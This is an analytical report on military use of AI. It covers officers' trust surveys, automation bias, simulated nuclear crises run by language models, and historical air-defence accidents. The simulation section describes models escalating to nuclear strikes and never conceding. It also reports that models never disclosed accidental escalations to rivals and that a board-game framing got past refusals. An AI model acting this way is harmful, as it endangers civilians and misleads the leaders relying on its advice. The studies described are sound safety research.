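The officers who decide how armies use AI are older than cadets and have more experience of war. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, some of whom will become generals and admirals. He asked them about hypothetical systems, so the results show their attitudes but not how well they would use a machine's advice.

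One survey gave each officer nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. It varied nine features at random, including the system's precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
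| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust in AI. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest, a difference almost three times as large as that between maximum and moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none. They trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or fully manual operation, so they were not simply opposed to automation. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

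Lushenko interprets the answers as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenarios described technology that army forces used against an enemy. An officer might trust a system to collect intelligence and still not want it to advise a president on whether to widen the war.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate survey in which different groups of officers read about AI making tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in a comparison group whose scenario specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. When people oversaw strategic AI, trust was 10.5 per cent lower than in the comparison group.

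The officers were most willing to support what Sparrow and Henschke call a minotaur, in which machines direct people in battle. Their support was about 6.5 per cent above the comparison group's, and significantly higher than their trust in the arrangement. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare they doubt, because senior leaders think faster targeting will decide future wars.

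Competition with China could be one source of that pressure. In this survey, officers who believed that the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so also tended to trust it more. But in the survey with nine features, trust was about the same whether the other country using the technology was China, Russia or an ally. An army could therefore adopt systems that its own officers distrust, so its decision to buy them would be weak evidence of whether those officers think they work.

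### Training and design

The cadets' results suggest that training may help people evaluate AI advice, but the study did not assign training at random. Michael Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. Most soldiers who use AI will not have spent years at an academy that made people and machines its theme for an academic year.

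A short course might even do harm if it gives people confidence without teaching them when the system fails. The curve in Horowitz and Kahn is consistent with this, since people with a moderate AI background switched most, but it compares different people rather than following the same people through training. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group, then measure how often each half accepted right and wrong advice.

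On-screen warnings have a mixed record. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver made an error of omission by not noticing the trailer either. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more alerts and checks. Kahn and colleagues note in a 2024 brief that the update came without training, that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and that regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

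The brief also uses Airbus and Boeing to argue that interfaces can mislead even highly trained pilots. The two companies have different philosophies about how people and automation share control, each with its own risks. The brief therefore recommends keeping the design consistent and clearly telling existing users about any changes. This matters for software like Maven because an update could change what a confidence score means without changing how the screen looks.

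According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs make people engage critically with advice and check it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A useful display might show the original image, its age, and the strongest evidence that an apparent armoured column is something else.

Participants in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may itself guard against automation bias. Military software often shows the advice first. When Maven puts a yellow box around a vehicle, the analyst sees what the machine has found before she forms her own view. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias in practice. An army could hide the label until the analyst has answered, but this would take time and would be impossible when the software's job is to find one vehicle in hours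 of video. It could still hide the label in a random sample of cases, or for strikes that might kill many civilians.

Better training for individuals will not help much if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust the software or its commanders punish those who question it. This problem is not limited to AI. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because managers treated the output of a faulty conventional accounting system as proof, even though a system error was a much more likely explanation.

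Armed forces could measure how well their own officers catch software errors by planting cases with known answers among the real work of an exercise, as airport security staff do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Suppose an officer reviews 100 planted recommendations that are right and 100 that are wrong. If she approves 95 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones, her approval is almost worthless as a check. She would be catching most of the errors if she approved 90 of the right ones and only 20 of the wrong ones. Planted cases can also test whether officers notice targets the software misses, if some contain a target deliberately left unmarked.

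## AI models as decision-makers in simulated crises

Nobody knows the correct answers to strategic questions, such as whether a nuclear threat would make a rival government back down, so an army can't test models on them the way it can test officers on identifying tanks in pictures. Researchers have instead put language models in charge of imaginary states to see what they do. These games are the most direct evidence of how models would handle strategic command, though few people propose giving a model that power in reality, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use.

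Most later work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in this study, eight software agents led fictional nations through 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

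Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts by giving both a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it could not show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Research in 2026 used newer models, longer games and many more repeated questions, and showed how much one model's behaviour can change from one test to another.

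### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known of the newer games, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

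On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Each then produced a signal, which stated an intended move, and an action, which could differ from it. They moved at the same time, choosing from a 30-step escalation ladder adapted from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each step a number but showed the models only the descriptions.

| Value | Steps on the ladder |
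|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, deployment, demonstration and threat |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

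In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one side reached 850. But the 95 per cent may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because a leader who went straight from conventional war to a threat at 850 would also have passed 450. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a much milder step.

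All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. The game simulated errors and unauthorised acts by giving each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 moves. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his rules gave the models little reason to concede. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher step, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding usually lost territory, and deaths did not affect the score.

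Deadlines made the largest difference. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Median of its highest step in each game | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in games without a deadline while it gradually lost territory, but it escalated in games with a deadline when waiting meant certain defeat. Claude, by contrast, did better without deadlines, winning all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

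However, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. In one, leaders were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of time and story. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

### One game, turn by turn

In a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini limited to 20 turns, each leader learned that its rival planned to overthrow its government. The conflict had become nuclear by turn 8, and Gemini wrote that this changed the strategic calculation "but does not end it". On turn 13, GPT-5.2 noted that its conventional forces were in poor condition and that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

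On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), and did so. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat (350) but chose a full-scale conventional assault (80).

By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and almost out of time. Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort and concluded that its rival was "bluffing". GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the move by three steps to an attack on the capital and population centres, and Gemini lost.

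Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for bluffing, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The record only weakly supports a deliberate trick. GPT-5.2's signal matched its choice on the last turn, and neither side could see the other's signal until the turn ended. GPT-5.2's stated reasons for that choice were that it was losing and had little time left. Gemini misjudged it based on its earlier behaviour, but that could have happened without any plan to deceive.

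GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, but it chose a move that could lead to it. If a move had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and accidents were equally likely to escalate it by one, two or three steps, a move at 725 would become all-out war about 3 per cent of the time.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models separate questions instead of running games. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and acquiring nuclear weapons. They varied the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

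In the escalation scenarios, models choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. No answer counts as correct. The main score is the share of answers that threaten or use nuclear force, with every scenario weighted equally. It ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Almost all of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini also chose no escalation most often, at 58 per cent. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

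Models also often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

| Model, escalation questions | All five answers the same | Answers mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

This could let an aide shop for the advice he wants. If a model has a chance q of recommending a nuclear option on a particular question, the chance of getting that recommendation at least once in k independent attempts is

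1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance of a nuclear recommendation on each attempt, is 20 per cent, five attempts have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one. Taking the majority of five answers would produce a nuclear recommendation only about 6 per cent of the time. But repetition does not remove a consistent bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

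The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. Across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish bias from sound judgement.

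### Why the results differ so much

Payne's models passed the threshold for nuclear use in most games, while the benchmark's models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Part of the gap comes from counting games in one case and answers in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves across both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. A model that looks safe on single questions could therefore be dangerous over a long crisis. For 95 per cent of games to include nuclear use, the chance per move would have to be about 9 per cent, so the design of the tests probably matters as well.

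A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state in the final round of a board game. According to the prompt, the state's leaders expected to win and the rival could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies and behaved very differently in each.

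| Test of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Touchent: told to win, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne: deadline | Reached 450 or higher in all 8 games |
| Payne: no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Jensen and colleagues: five options in expert scenarios | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Language had a large effect on some models. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, while an instruction to do it in Japanese gave 37 per cent. A staff officer might add such an instruction to make the output easier to read, without realising that it could change the advice.

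Changing only the country names in a prompt can change a model's decision. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which models decided whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when it led China. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so testing one model may reveal little about another from the same company.

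League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that a model's goal matters most. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

This evidence comes from only three set-ups, with a few runs each. The models could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and how it chooses moves. These runs would take few resources and would show how much of the escalation comes from the game.

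### Reasoning or imitation

Models may escalate because they have learned from writing about escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy deal heavily with threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training data.

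Payne's game may have encouraged imitation, because its two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is young, charismatic and Harvard-educated, and the other is a party veteran known for dramatic gestures. Payne replies that different models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, and that the real Cold War did not end in nuclear strikes. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply copied history, but they could still have been imitating different kinds of strategic writing.

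A better test is whether a model's decisions change when the facts do. In one of Payne's games, Claude received intelligence reports of an imminent nuclear attack. It noted gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, much as a Soviet officer doubted a missile alarm in 1983. But in League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. Evidently, a model that can adapt in one game may still repeat history in another. This is especially dangerous in strategy because a crisis may resemble a famous one but differ in an important detail.

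### From a game to a crisis

People know when they are playing a war game and may take risks that they would avoid in a real crisis. A model receives only text and data, so an exercise and a real crisis could look identical to it. In that respect, games might predict a model's behaviour in a crisis better than they predict a general's.

That depends on the inputs being similar. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates he found may therefore be a poor guide to what the same models would do if the request were plainly real. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answer.

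A fairer baseline for Payne's 95 per cent would be people playing the same game with the same rules, information and deadlines, rather than the record of real leaders, none of whom has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Those leaders were not playing a game, and League and Dawson note that human wargamers also have a strong bias towards action. Payne had no human players. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a wide range of people.

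CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames on AI and nuclear crises whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. People with that experience would be a better comparison for AI models than students. If a model is meant to replace a president and a cabinet, it should be compared with a team that can argue and consult experts.

The historical record is also too short to show that human leaders handle nuclear crises safely. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 20 serious nuclear crises since 1945 and none led to nuclear use. The true risk per crisis could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that risk 20 crises in a row would pass without nuclear use about one time in twenty. Human leaders may have been lucky, so a model would not need a perfect record to match them, but no study has yet shown that a model does match them.

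### What simulations can still do

Simulations can reveal dangerous behaviour without predicting how often it would occur. In 18 of Payne's 21 games, at least one accident made a move more aggressive than the model playing it had chosen. That model learned of the accident, but no model ever told its rival that such a move was unintended, and rivals treated these moves as deliberate. If two automated governments behaved this way, a technical fault could lead to a flash war.

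A defence ministry could test a model for this behaviour before using it, varying the deadline, language and countries. A bad result would be a good reason to reject the model or restrict its use, but a good result would be weaker evidence in its favour, because GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline.

Simulations can also help people plan. Panda and Reddie regard games between models as a poor guide to human crises, but they see uses for models in writing scenarios, suggesting how an adversary might respond and analysing hundreds of pages of notes after a game. Leo Keay goes further in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. He ran hundreds of simulations of wars involving the United States and China. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and tended to begin when a side was about to lose the regional war, before its survival was at stake.

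Keay reports that human exercises led him to similar conclusions. This agreement is encouraging, but the simulation was not fully independent of such exercises because he used findings from wargames to build it. Planners could still use the results as a list of possibilities to investigate. For instance, if 50 of 500 runs escalated after an attack on early-warning satellites, planners would have a reason to study that attack, but not to conclude that it carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war.

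### Deciding and advising

The models in Payne's study made the decisions themselves. In the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, the models gave recommendations, but no leader received them, so those studies do not show how a person would respond to the advice. If a model recommended a nuclear option 20 per cent of the time and a leader accepted one in ten of those recommendations, the leader would choose a nuclear option on the model's advice 2 per cent of the time. That is safer than letting the model decide, as long as the leader has time to think and is willing to refuse.

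Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should "augment, not replace, human judgment". But the benchmark's results also count against relying on a model's advice, since a leader could receive opposite recommendations from two identical requests. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

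An adviser can also do harm by leaving out options. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne's models never chose concessions. If an adviser never suggested them either, a president might reject every nuclear option and still miss the deal that could end the crisis.

Staffs can reduce this risk by asking for a wider range of options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed choices in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives the models proposed often combined the listed choices or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A leader's staff could require every set of options to include at least one concession and the best case for it. They could also have people who have not seen the model's list draw up their own.

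## Accidents with automated air defence and missile warning

Air defence and missile warning have the longest record of people sharing lethal decisions with machines. Unlike simulations, inquiries into accidents with these systems record what people did when they thought the missiles were real. The older systems applied rules that engineers had written in advance, such as a range of speeds or a missing radio reply, and did not learn from data as modern AI does. Their technical faults are therefore a poor guide to how a language model or image recognition system will fail, but the accidents are a better guide to how people behave, because an officer with one minute to judge a symbol on a screen faces much the same problem whatever software put it there.

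### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Tensions were high. The National Park Service recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

The system reported one missile, then four more. A button on Petrov's panel flashed the word "Start", and he later recalled 15 seconds of shock. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up a chain of command that could approve a nuclear counterstrike. He judged the warning false, but could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and had not. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

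According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes satellites and radars as the system's two main components. Radars cannot see over the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became stronger as time passed.

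A calculation with invented numbers shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. If a false alarm was also 25 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, the odds against an attack would rise to 2,500 to 1. But an officer who relied only on similar arithmetic would dismiss almost every warning, including a real one. The radars mattered because they could provide other evidence strong enough to change the odds.

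Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The danger was real. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) notes that thousands of Soviet warheads were ready for use at short notice. But Petrov's job was to report, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. An account quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that the warning of a five-missile salvo had already triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. If so, Petrov was not the only person who could have stopped a mistaken counterstrike.

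### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded its sensor data and the buttons pressed by most of its operators. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

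In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's transponder answers a radio challenge with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew associated the Mode II code 1100 with Iran's F-14 fighters.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
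| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator saw Mode II code 1100 and reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer said it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The captain held fire as it passed 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Began to report that it was descending |
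| 06:54:05 | 10 to 12 miles, above 12,000 feet, about 380 knots | The captain turned the firing key; one operator recalled 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it, and it never sent a Mode II code. The two errors had different causes.

The operator probably did see code 1100, but from another aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but his IFF display did not follow it and kept checking the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The central Aegis record was correct, but the IFF display had helped to mislead the operator.

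The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that belief. The officer reporting the altitude was convinced he was watching an F-14, and by the end he was shouting. He may also have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude.

Someone on Vincennes may also have looked up the airliner by an old track number. The airliner was first tracked on Vincennes as 4474, then as 4131, the number another American ship had given it. Minutes later a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on Vincennes looked up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that an operator recalled for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between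 ships, but a person could still have used the old number. The similar speeds could be a coincidence.

Captain William Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His ship was turning hard at 30 knots because one of its guns had jammed, and books and equipment were falling off desks. His large screens could not show altitude, so he relied on an officer beside him for it. The officer's small display showed the correct altitude, but he did not check it. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people he trusted.

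Vincennes' air-defence coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

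Officials disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crowe had repeated the crew's errors in public, describing the plane as diving and outside its air corridor when it was climbing within the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

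Fogarty found no negligence by the crew and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The defence secretary withdrew the only reprimand, against one officer. Iran called the shootdown reckless and illegal. President Reagan expressed deep regret, and the two governments reached a settlement in 1996.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot's computer classifies what its radar detects and shows the crew the result as a symbol. The system's main task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

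Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found a long chain of causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry said they should have been based on the missiles Iraq had. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight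 path changed.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The missile battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler check that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a cause, though a transponder without power could not have responded to that check either.

A wider view of the airspace might have helped more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see what other units knew about the aircraft. The human in the loop therefore had to check the machine using evidence that came almost entirely from the machine itself.

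In early April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Links between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar were much weaker than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

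Training had made the mismatch worse. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network that made the same mistake would have no such list of rules, so finding the cause could be much harder.

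### Two slogans that fail

Petrov was right to overrule the warning system. On the USS Vincennes, the crew misreported data that the ship's system had recorded correctly, and the Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. A reader might conclude from Petrov's case alone that people should always have the final say, or from the Vincennes case alone that they should be left out.

People made the decisions to fire on the Airbus and the Tornado, so requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented either shootdown. Involving more people would not necessarily have helped either. Three others on Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. Headquarters approved the plan to fire if warnings failed, but it had no usable live data link to check the crew's claims.

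People still make such mistakes with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed poor awareness, rushed training and equipment failures. This time they were harder on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose.

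Friendly fire can happen without an automated battery. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down.

The Vincennes case gives more support to the view that operators should trust the machine. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. But accounts that say the crew rejected a correct identification by the computer go too far. Crowe pointed out that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. It correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, but a person still had to interpret them.

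Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on which rule it followed. One of the ship's automatic rules labelled high, fast tracks as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of at least 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's. Standing orders contained a much broader rule, under which the crew labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". A machine programmed to fire on any such aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have shot down the Airbus even with accurate data. Crist ordered a correction to the standing-order rule after the shootdown.

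These cases suggest that a check needs independent evidence and a way to reach the person deciding. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar data. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the symbol on their screen against, and Rogers never saw the altitude reading that contradicted his staff's reports. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Software could also flag any spoken report that contradicted its data. Letting the software block a launch would be riskier, because an attacking aircraft can also be climbing.

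### Why famous cases give no error rate

People remember Petrov because the alarm was false and the stakes were enormous, but they rarely hear about operators who correctly ignore a faulty reading on a routine shift. To estimate how often people improve on a warning system, researchers would need a record of all its alarms, true and false, and how people responded to each one.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes another false alarm, on 9 November 1979, when American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike. Even a fuller list of such alarms would not show how often officers would miss a real attack, because no real nuclear attack has tested these systems. An officer who dismissed every warning out of habit would have the same perfect record as one with excellent judgement.

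The Patriot has better figures, but its friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured against engagements or sorties. The US Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft and nine missiles engaged. Against 41,000 coalition sorties, the same two shootdowns give a rate of about 1 in 20,000.

Both figures are also very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes in eleven would be consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 52 per cent. For sorties, the range would be about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 6,000. Neither figure can be used to estimate what would have happened with more human control, because no comparable group of batteries operated that way.

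### Why armed forces keep automatic modes

The 18 per cent would fall sharply in a larger missile war. If an enemy fired 500 ballistic missiles and Patriot engaged them all, but also fired on two friendly aircraft it had misclassified as missiles, only 0.4 per cent of its engagements would be friendly fire. The same number of airmen would still die.

Suppose that requiring a person to approve each shot saved both aircraft but took so long that one missile in ten got through. In an attack of 500 missiles, fifty would land, and a commander defending a city or a crowded base could reasonably choose the automatic mode. In an attack of only nine, about one would land, and the choice would be much closer.

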